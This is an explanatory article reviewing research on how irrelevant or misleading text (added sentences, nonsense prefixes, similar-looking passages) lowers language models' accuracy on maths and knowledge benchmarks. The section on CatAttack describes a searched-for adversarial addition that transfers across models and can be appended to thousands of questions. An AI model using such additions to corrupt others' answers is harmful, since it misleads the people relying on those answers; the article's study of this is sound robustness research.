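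In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. How old is Jessica now? Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which doesn't affect the answer. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved the original under three kinds of instruction, but answered 14, 2 and 12 on the altered version. It reached 2 through a calculation involving the father, and 14 and 12 by subtracting the six years instead of adding them.

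The team checked that each added sentence was acceptable English and didn't change the answer, but not that it was plausible. In one problem, for example, Claire's father would have been 14 when she was born.

### From 100 problems to 58,052

Shi and colleagues drew 1,000 GSM8K problems at random and picked 100 that at least one of their methods could solve. For each problem they prepared eight sentence patterns, four on the problem's topic and four on unrelated topics, such as somebody's shoe size.

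Most patterns have a blank for a person and a blank for a number. There are ten options for the person, half of them related to someone in the problem ("Jeanne's sister") and half unrelated ("Ada"). There are eight options for the number, four within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution and four much larger or smaller. That makes up to 640 versions of each problem, and the full benchmark has 58,052, or about 580 per problem.

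Adding an irrelevant sentence about another person can make a question ambiguous. After a sentence about Kim's mother planting potatoes, the "she" in "How many cherry saplings does she have left?" could mean Kim or her mother, so the team replaced it with "Kim".

GSM-IC has three scores:

- *Micro accuracy* is the share of all altered problems that the model solves.
- *Macro accuracy* is the share of the base problems for which the model solves every altered version.
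- *Normalised accuracy* is either of these divided by the model's accuracy on the clean base problems.

The table shows Codex's results in per cent with four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Clean | Micro | Macro | Normalised macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example solved step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Example split into smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Example solved with a Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
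| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The paper's summary says that at most 18% of the problems Codex solved without a distractor stayed solved whichever distractor was added. In the table, however, the 18% is a share of all 100 base problems. As a share of the 94 that Codex solved without a distractor, it is 19.1%.

### How harsh macro accuracy is

Under macro accuracy, one mistake on any version of a problem counts as a failure on the whole problem. If a model solves each version 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it would solve all of 40 versions 67% of the time (0.99^40), but all of 580 versions only 0.3% of the time (0.99^580). Macro accuracy therefore means little without the number of versions.

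To save money, Shi and colleagues ran only 4,000 of the 58,052 problems, chosen at random, or about 40 versions of each base problem. The highest macro accuracy in the table is 18%, meaning that the model solved every version of 18% of the base problems. If errors were independent, a model would have to solve each version 95.8% of the time to reach that score. Codex reached it with a prompt that gave a micro accuracy of only 77.5%, so its errors must have been concentrated on some of the base problems. Its macro accuracy would probably have been lower on the full benchmark, which has more versions of each base problem.

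The team's choice of base problems probably also exaggerates the drop. With the step-by-step example, Codex solved 60.3% of the GSM8K development problems but 95% of the 100 chosen ones, because the team chose only problems that at least one method had solved. Codex may have solved a few of these by luck, and any change to the wording could then have led it to a wrong answer. Testing a harmless rewording of each problem would have shown how often this happened, but the team didn't do so.

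This doesn't affect comparisons between distractors. With the step-by-step example, Codex solved 63.1% of problems with an on-topic sentence and 80.7% with an off-topic one. The person and the number in the added sentence mattered less. Codex solved 68.3% when the person was related to someone in the problem and 76.6% otherwise. It solved 70.2% when the number was of a similar size and 74.6% otherwise.

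### What helped

Shi and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", putting an irrelevant fact in the worked example, and taking the most common of 20 answers. The table shows the effect of each when the worked example was split into smaller questions.

| Remedy | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 80.6 | 25.0 |
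| Distractor in the worked example | 80.7 | 28.0 |
| Most common of 20 answers | 93.4 | 45.0 |

Voting helped most, but it takes 20 times as much computing. At least one of Codex's 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, but that is little help to someone who can't tell which answer is right.

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information takes almost no effort, and it did not clearly lower accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems. A model can leave out an irrelevant sentence, but it still has to read a misspelt word, and warning GPT-4 about typos made no difference in *DecodingTrust*.

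More worked examples did not always help. Giving Codex four instead of one raised its accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on altered problems with more than two steps, from 70.8% to 69.4%.

### Five small kiwis

Most GSM-IC distractors are easy for a person to dismiss. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) wrote distractors that seem relevant. They first turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. They then added a misleading statement to make a second set, GSM-NoOp, short for "no operation" because the statement requires no calculation.

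In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table compares accuracy on the templates with and without such a statement. All models saw eight worked examples first.

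| Model | Without the statement | With the statement | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

Worked examples helped less here than in GSM-IC. Several models' accuracy changed little even when they were shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the misleading statement. Eight solved problems with other misleading statements left Llama3-8B's accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered that of a Phi-3 model. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

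*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the paper is still commonly cited. But the paper tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest, o1-preview, lost the least accuracy. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering. Current leading models do the same, so the results for Phi-3-mini are a poor guide to them.

### The statistical dispute

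The main criticism of *GSM-Symbolic* concerns a different result in the paper. Most models did worse on the templates than on the 100 original problems, although only the names and numbers had changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was fragile, and possibly that they had seen the originals in training.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that many of these drops could be due to chance. The paper's significance test treated the score on the original problems as exact, but it came from only 100 questions. Phi-3-mini, for example, fell from 85.0% on the originals to 80.7% on the templates. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the 85.0% alone is about 7 points.

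Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions. They replied that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should solve it every time the names are changed, so chance should play almost no part. This is an argument about consistency, which an average score tests poorly. Their more direct evidence is that Gemma2-9B sometimes failed on a renamed version of a problem it had solved.

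*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for which versions come from the same problem. Only eight showed a significant change. The templates also contain larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

None of this explains the GSM-NoOp results, which Długosz and colleagues did not analyse. Chance may explain Phi-3-mini's 4-point drop on the templates, but not its further 63-point drop when the problems included a misleading statement.

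### Whether the added fact is irrelevant

A more serious objection to GSM-NoOp is that its statements may not be irrelevant. Facts in a school problem are usually there for a reason, and pupils learn to look for a use for each one. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation similarly assume that what others say is relevant. A reader told that five of Oliver's kiwis are small may guess that he was meant to throw them away.

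That guess is hard to defend for the kiwis, since small kiwis still count and the problem doesn't mention throwing any away. Two other problems in the paper are less clear. One is to work out what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given their current prices and "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The right answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. The other is to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The difference is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39.

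Both of the benchmark's answers are correct, but "assuming" and "if" make the extra fact look like a condition of the question. A careful person might answer $291 and wonder why the question included inflation. These extra facts are more like tricks than like the irrelevant details people include when they ask a chatbot for help.

Neither GSM-IC nor GSM-NoOp reports answers from people, which would help settle how misleading the wording is. Shi and colleagues do cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and adults worse at solving problems.

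### The same number in a harmless sentence

Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Qu and Gomes made their own for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three misleading statements for each template, and the researchers picked one that did not affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract.

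They also wrote two kinds of control sentence. One uses the misleading statement's number in a neutral description, and the other contains no digits. These controls separate the effects of extra text, an extra number and a fact that seems to matter. The table shows the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for models reasoning step by step.

| Model | Neutral sentence, no digits | Neutral sentence, same number | Misleading statement |
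|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |

An extra sentence did almost no harm by itself. It did some harm when it contained a number, and much more when it suggested that the number mattered. This fits the objection about relevance, because the models were reacting to what the sentence implied. But their errors still count as failures, because the researchers had chosen statements that should not affect the answer.

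The size of the drop also depends on who writes the statements and how the test is run. Gemma-2-9B lost 57 points on the original GSM-NoOp, nearly twice as much as in Qu and Gomes's test. The original also gave the models eight worked examples, while Qu and Gomes gave none.

Qu and Gomes then looked for where the mistake arises in the 80 layers through which Llama-3.3-70B processes text. They took problems that Llama solved with the neutral sentence but not with the misleading one, and copied its internal values from the neutral version into the misleading version. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. In other tests, Llama seemed to choose its calculations between those layers, so the researchers concluded that the misleading statement corrupts the plan rather than the arithmetic.

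They could also correct some of the mistakes by doubling the output of certain *attention heads*, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Doubling the output of 134 heads in these layers corrected 51% of the wrong answers, while doing the same to a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere corrected 19%. In about a fifth of the mistakes, the model was therefore close enough to the right answer that an arbitrary change could correct it.

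### Unrelated sentences found by search

An unrelated sentence can cause more errors if somebody searches for one that works. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CatAttack, a search for short additions that make DeepSeek-V3 fail at maths problems. The researchers then tried the successful additions on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step. The best-known one, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

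A model whose error rate doubles from 2% to 4% has lost only 2 percentage points of accuracy. The result also doesn't show that random facts about animals are harmful, since this one came from a search. The search also kept a question suggesting that the answer could be around 175. This is a wrong hint rather than an irrelevant fact, and a model might reasonably give it some weight.

Still, the attack worked on a model other than the one used for the search, as attacks on AdvGLUE had done. An attacker also didn't need to know the problem in advance, and could add the same sentence to thousands of questions.

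### Distractors that cannot affect the answer

Researchers can avoid the dispute over relevance by building problems in which the extra facts provably can't affect the answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called GSM-DC.

A program first draws a *dependency graph*, in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity is needed to calculate another. It then marks the quantities needed for the answer, in the order of calculation. This is the solution path. In one problem, the path has three quantities:

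1. The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
2. The Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than that, which makes 4.
3. The Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets.

The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. The program then adds distractors, which are quantities off the path. One is the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which is 4. Another is the number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus, which is the sum of all three quantities on the path. Distractors can depend on quantities on the path, but never the other way round. Finally, the program turns every quantity into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

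The sum is 4 × 4 = 16, but the benchmark's answer is 1 because it uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5. This avoids large numbers but leaves only five possible answers, so a guess is right about one time in five.

GSM-DC gives each solution three scores, each either 1 or 0:

- *Step accuracy* is 1 if every calculation is right and uses only quantities that the model has already worked out.
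- *Path accuracy* is 1 if the model uses every necessary quantity and no unnecessary ones, even if it makes mistakes in the arithmetic.
- *Answer accuracy* is 1 if the final answer is right.

The first two scores are strict. A model counts as having left the solution path if it calculates the number of Seafood Supermarkets, even if it then discards that number as unnecessary and reaches the right answer.

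Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems per condition. Each model was given five worked examples and some background on the relevant dependencies. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less. The researchers attribute this to the format the models learned from the examples, but the small number of possible answers must have helped too.

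Grok-3-Beta failed on 57% of the five-step problems with a single distractor, but this test had no condition without distractors, so there is no way to tell how many of those problems it would have failed anyway.

The researchers also report that the error rate rises as a power of the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent is about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between 1 and 15 distractors. But the step accuracies above imply that the error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, so the formula does not fit them.

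A second experiment did include clean problems. The team trained copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on GSM-DC problems of up to 15 steps and tested them on new problems of the same lengths. The table shows the copies' step accuracy.

| Training problems | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0 | 35.9 |
| Many distractors | 82.3 | 78.0 |

In GSM-DC, training on problems with many distractors removed most of the harm they caused and did not worsen results on problems without them. This is evidence against Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that training could not easily fix such failures, although the training and test problems came from the same program. On problems with 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, step accuracy with distractors rose only from 13.2% to 18.6%.

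### Irrelevant rules in a chain of logic

Distractors did much less harm in a recent test of logic. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), Islam, Ameen and Hamid gave 16 open models four rules that form a chain: if A then B, if B then C, and so on to E. The models were told that A is true and had to say whether E is true, false or indeterminate. They replaced the letters with random meaningless names and mixed in 1 to 128 rules about other names.

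Most models' accuracy stayed stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules, and nine of the 16 models never fell below 95%, even with 128. The exceptions were not always the smallest models. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 90% at 32 rules, and the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% at 64. Each condition had only 20 trials, so 90% means two mistakes, and small differences between models mean little. The study included no leading commercial models.

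The logic test is easier than GSM-DC in several ways. The irrelevant rules never mention a name from the chain, so a model can find the right rules by matching names. In GSM-DC, the distractors share campuses and shops with the solution, and some are calculated from it. The logic test also has no arithmetic and scores only the final word.

The scoring is also flawed, because the right answer in this part of the test is always "true" and a model that gave that answer every time would get full marks. Another part of the test would expose such a model. In that part, the researchers added a statement that contradicts the middle of a five-step chain, such as "C is false", and counted only "indeterminate" as correct. Gemma 3 27B scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules and 0% with a contradiction. It may have followed the chain correctly each time and missed the contradiction, but it would have got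 the same scores by ignoring the rules and always answering "true".

The results for gpt-oss-20b are better evidence. It answered "indeterminate" to 72.5% of the contradictory problems, so it was not answering "true" to everything. It still made no mistakes with 128 irrelevant rules. A version of the test in which half the chains had a missing link would test all 16 models properly.

The contradictions also show the opposite problem to distraction, where a model ignores a fact that matters. All seven models tuned to give short answers scored almost zero on them. The prompt had no instruction to answer "indeterminate" when the rules conflict, so some models may have noticed the conflict and still answered "true".

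## Irrelevant text placed around a question

A chatbot often receives much more text than the question itself. A user may paste in a long document or change the subject late in a conversation, and the chatbot's web search may return unhelpful pages. GSM-IC adds one irrelevant fact to a maths problem, but a tester can also leave the question unchanged and put thousands of irrelevant words before it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues did this with meaningless words.

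### Ten texts of made-up words

The team combined letters at random to make up words, removed any real English words, and strung the rest together into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. One begins "nwz grfogdm qzdk". A text like this can't contain a hint or a false claim, so there is no dispute about whether it is relevant, unlike with the small kiwis in GSM-NoOp.

The team used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from a fourth, GPQA. Eight models answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times after made-up text.

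The change for question i is

Δ(i) = share correct with the text − share correct without it

*Instability* (INS) is the average size of this change over all N questions, whichever direction it goes in:

INS = ( |Δ(1)| + |Δ(2)| + ... + |Δ(N)| ) / N

*Worst-tail degradation* (WTD) is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lost the most:

WTD = − (average of Δ over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δ)

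Suppose the text raises a model's success rate on one question from 40% to 70% and lowers it on another from 90% to 60%. The model's average accuracy on the two questions stays at 65%, but its INS is 30 points.

INS can still miss some changes because it averages over the ten texts before taking the absolute value. If five texts raised a question's success rate from 50% to 80% and the other five lowered it to 20%, the average change would be zero. A user has only one text in front of a question, so INS may understate how much that text matters.

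### Subtracting chance

Both scores would be above zero even if the text had no effect. A model that gets a question right half the time, with or without the text, might answer correctly 12 times out of 20 without it and 9 times out of 20 with it, an apparent loss of 15 percentage points. On average, chance alone makes two such sets of 20 differ by about 12.5 points.

This is a bigger problem for WTD, because it is calculated from the questions with the unluckiest results. If every question in a benchmark were a coin toss like this one, the worst tenth would seem to lose about 27 points.

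Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 experiments in which the text had no effect, and subtracted the scores that chance alone produced. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's worst tenth lost 20.6 points, of which chance accounted for 10.6, leaving 10.0.

As a second check, they used half of the answers to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that bad luck in the first half could not inflate the measured loss. With this method, GPT-5.5 lost 12.0 points on MMLU-Pro. All eight models showed a larger loss on MMLU-Pro and GPQA than with subtraction, so subtraction probably removes a little too much.

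### Stable accuracy, unstable answers

GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by up to 12.2 points. For Mistral-Large-3, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by up to 53.2 points. The table shows both measures for six of the models, in percentage points, after subtracting chance.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, INS | MMLU-Pro, WTD | GPQA, INS | GPQA, WTD |
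|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 | 15.3 | 1.3 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 | 15.9 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok-4.20, no reasoning | 5.4 | 21.4 | 6.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8.4 | 47.3 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

INS is more useful than WTD for somebody with a single question. GPT-5.5's INS of 2.4 points could come from made-up text changing the outcome of only about one answer in 40, and some of those changes are from wrong to right. For Mistral-Large-3, the figure is about one in 12. WTD matters more to a company that sends the same kind of question thousands of times, because its question could be in the worst tenth.

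In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.4 was asked to calculate 22 / 2 + 9 with reasoning switched off, once with the made-up words and once without. Both replies opened with the wrong option, 19. Without the made-up words, the model then calculated 11 + 9 = 20 and switched to the right option, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. In a question about the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss, adding the made-up words changed a wrong answer to a right one. The instructions asked for an answer with a brief explanation, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand may choose an option before working anything out.

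The affected questions differed from model to model, and the correlation between any two models' changes was close to zero. Noisy measurements don't explain this, because when the team split one model's answers into two halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. A tester therefore can't use a list of one model's fragile questions to protect another model.

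The effect of a short irrelevant text does not predict the effect of a long one. Ten tokens of made-up words were enough to change some answers. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

The team also tried more realistic text, using random web pages and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. Both changed answers too. The earlier questions produced the highest INS, perhaps because they look most like the question that follows.

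### Copying words from the text

Nonsense in front of a question could affect the answer through *contextual entrainment*, the tendency of a language model to give a higher score to any token that has already appeared, whether or not it is relevant. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, measured the effect as

Δ(t) = s(t, with the added text) − s(t, without it)

where s is the score that the model gives token t before the scores become probabilities.

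In one test, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh made "Promotion" a more likely answer, although it makes no sense as one. In all five models tested, irrelevant words placed before a question became 10 to 100 times more likely as answers. But their probability usually started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the models would still seldom choose them.

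The boost was also larger when the added text made a false statement, for example that bananas are green on the inside, than when it made a true one.

The team then looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B responsible for the effect and, for questions about capital cities, identified 36 of its 1,024 attention heads. With the added text, the distracting word was on average the model's 38th most likely answer. Switching off the 36 heads moved it down to about 1,290th, not far from its rank of 1,757th without the added text, and barely affected the model's other abilities. However, the right capital ranked first on average throughout, so on these questions entrainment made a wrong word more likely without usually changing the answer.

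The effect also depends on a model's size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured it in seven versions of Cerebras-GPT, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at rejecting false claims but worse at ignoring stray words. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. A boost of 1.97 makes the word about seven times as likely relative to any word whose score stays the same. Cerebras-GPT is an old family that lacks the further training chatbots receive, so the trend may not hold for the larger models people use now.

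Entrainment can't fully explain the results with made-up words. It makes a model more likely to repeat what it has read, but "grfogdm" is not an answer to any of the questions, so raising its score doesn't favor option B over option C. There is some overlap because a tokenizer cuts made-up words into short pieces that also occur in real ones, but this gives the model very little useful text to copy. Something else must have affected the answers, and Zhang and colleagues leave identifying it to future work.

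Results tended to change more on questions a model was already unsure of. The correlation was 0.21, though noise in the data would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. Uncertainty therefore accounts for some of the instability, but a model's success rate on the clean question is a poor predictor of whether added text will affect its answer.

### Text that resembles the question

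Losses are much larger when the added text looks relevant. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark of 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. Three datasets test answering from documents, and three test reasoning, including GPQA and the 2025 AIME maths competition. Three more test for social bias and for signs that a model values its own survival. In the last two, the model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline.

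Each question appeared in four versions: alone, after random documents, after random conversations between other people and a chatbot, and after a *hard negative*, a text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it. The document datasets came with hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for most of the other datasets, with instructions to make the problem harder without changing the right answer. Lee and colleagues then had a language model check the texts, and removed 2.7% of the questions. Most of the added texts were longer than 12,000 tokens.

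The table shows each model's plain average over the 11 datasets, calculated from the published scores. The last column is the paper's own figure for the relative drop with hard negatives.

| Model | Alone | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Published drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 34.2% |
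| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 | 43.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 | 80.6% |

The paper's summary reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models", but that figure is for the lowest-scoring one, an 8-billion-parameter model. It also depends on Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. The harmonic mean of 99 and 1 is about 2, while their plain average is 50. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on the shop task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and this dominates its overall result. By the plain average, its relative drop is 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29%. These are still large losses, especially since the models had several attempts at each question on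 most of the datasets, and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Another claim in the paper goes further than its data. Lee and colleagues write that random text is enough to make a model misbehave, and cite the social bias questions, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%. But the models got those lower scores with hard negatives. With random documents, they scored 90.0% and 87.0%.

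To study similarity directly, the team sorted the added texts into five groups by how close in meaning they were to the question. Accuracy fell from the least similar group to the most similar, and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer texts did not lead to longer answers, which suggests that the models used the extra words to work out whether the text mattered. But the most similar texts probably include many that Gemini was told to write to make the problem harder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of similarity from that of the instruction.

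*The Powerless Noise* (2026) reran an experiment on two older models, Llama 2 and MPT, in which the models received one document with the answer and several without it. Documents on a similar subject always lowered accuracy. Random documents lowered Llama 2's accuracy when the document with the answer was far from the question, but raised it when that document was right next to the question.

Irrelevant text can resemble the answer so closely that the question becomes impossible to answer. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to find a number in a text. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the text also contained sentences about a differently labelled number, such as a "backup code". It fell to almost zero when the added sentences were identical to the right one except for the number. This drop reflects the question more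 than the model, because nothing in the text shows which number is right. With two such decoys, a guess would be right a third of the time, and the model was right in 5 of 15 trials. With 50 decoys, a guess would rarely be right, and the model never was.

### When more reasoning helps

A model can use extra reasoning to correct a slip, but also to pursue an irrelevant detail. The studies found both effects.

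In the tests with made-up words, a little reasoning helped a lot. GPT-5.4's INS and WTD both fell sharply when its reasoning effort went from none to low. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, but when the instructions told it to think step by step, its WTD fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA. On SimpleQA it fell less, from 11.8 to 7.6. Working through a calculation can expose a mistake, but it doesn't help much with a fact the model failed to recall.

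Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the remaining WTD for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few arithmetic errors, but it still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

With hard negatives, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. On every benchmark they examined this way, the longer answers were more often wrong. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may write more.

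An earlier study, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), helps to separate the two. The researchers told each model that it had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant mathematical puzzles or pieces of computer code, and asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer was always two. In one version they ranked answers by length, as Lee and colleagues later did, and in the other they set the amount of reasoning themselves.

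With five puzzles, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. It did not fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so confusion probably made this model's answers longer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% whether or not the researchers set the amount of reasoning, which is better evidence that the reasoning itself lowered accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady when the researchers set its effort, though it also tended to write less than the other two.

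These models are from 2025, and the task is unusual because the question is so easy that it needs no reasoning. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM-IC, where the problems take some work to solve.

Irrelevant text can also make a model reason too little. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put a long passage from Shakespeare's plays in front of difficult questions. The table shows the results on GPQA.

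| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 89.6 | 12,927 | 10,922 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 82.1 | 12,364 | 6,939 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 | 82.6 | 3,638 | 2,047 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 | 78.0 | 11,121 | 7,619 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 | 57.6 | 10,762 | 3,711 |

All five models wrote less, but only gpt-oss-120b lost much accuracy. On 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the five models lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points. In a closer look at 30 of these problems, most of the loss came from the medium and hard ones.

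The Shakespeare passage did not seem to confuse the models. The reasoning that the researchers read included only a brief mention that the passage was irrelevant. But the models did less checking. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the reasoning before the first possible answer was only 12% shorter, while the reasoning after it was 36% shorter.

To check that the added text caused this, the researchers took nearly finished pieces of reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue from there. With no Shakespeare in front, the model stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it stopped 46% of the time and used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less than half as often. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the difference must have come from the surrounding text.

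Making the model check again recovered part of the loss. Gemma's accuracy on the Olympiad problems was 72.7% when they appeared alone and 67.0% when they followed text by Shakespeare. Adding a sentence that told Gemma to check everything raised its accuracy to 68.3%, and also removing the Shakespeare text before the check raised it to 71.8%. Asking for maximum effort at the start helped Gemma and Qwen3.5 but lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 64.0% to 61.8%.

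The shorter reasoning in this study is compatible with the longer reasoning in *Lost in the Noise*, because a model can recognize a Shakespeare passage as irrelevant in one sentence but needs more reasoning to rule out text that seems to be about the question.

The results for gpt-oss-120b are harder to reconcile. Adding Shakespeare lowered its GPQA accuracy by 20.7 points, but adding made-up words changed its accuracy on almost the same questions by at most 6.6 points, because the average size of the change per question, before any correction, was no larger than that. The amount of reasoning may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, and on MMLU-Pro the model wrote only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning even at high effort. In *Reasoning Shift* it wrote more than 10,000 on GPQA, so the irrelevant text could cut out far more checking.

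Models built to reason aren't reliably harder to distract than others. In the logic test by Islam and colleagues, some ordinary models handled irrelevant rules better than some reasoning models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam with and without a *red herring*, or misleading information. The red herring lowered the accuracy of 37 models, and the reasoning models lost about as much as the rest. It also made the models without a reasoning mode slightly more consistent, because they gave the same wrong answer more often.

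### Training models to ignore it

The training that turns a language model into a chatbot often makes it more sensitive to irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues compared two open models before and after this training, using MMLU questions with 1,000 tokens of made-up words added. WTD rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.5 to 40.7 for Gemma-4-12B, and INS also rose.

Part of the increase may come from the models becoming more certain of their answers. For these models, the team measured the probability of the right option instead of sampling answers. If training makes a model more certain of whichever option it prefers, a switch away from the right option might lower that probability from 90% to 10%, compared with a drop from 60% to 40% before the training. Both scores would then rise even if the model switched no more often.

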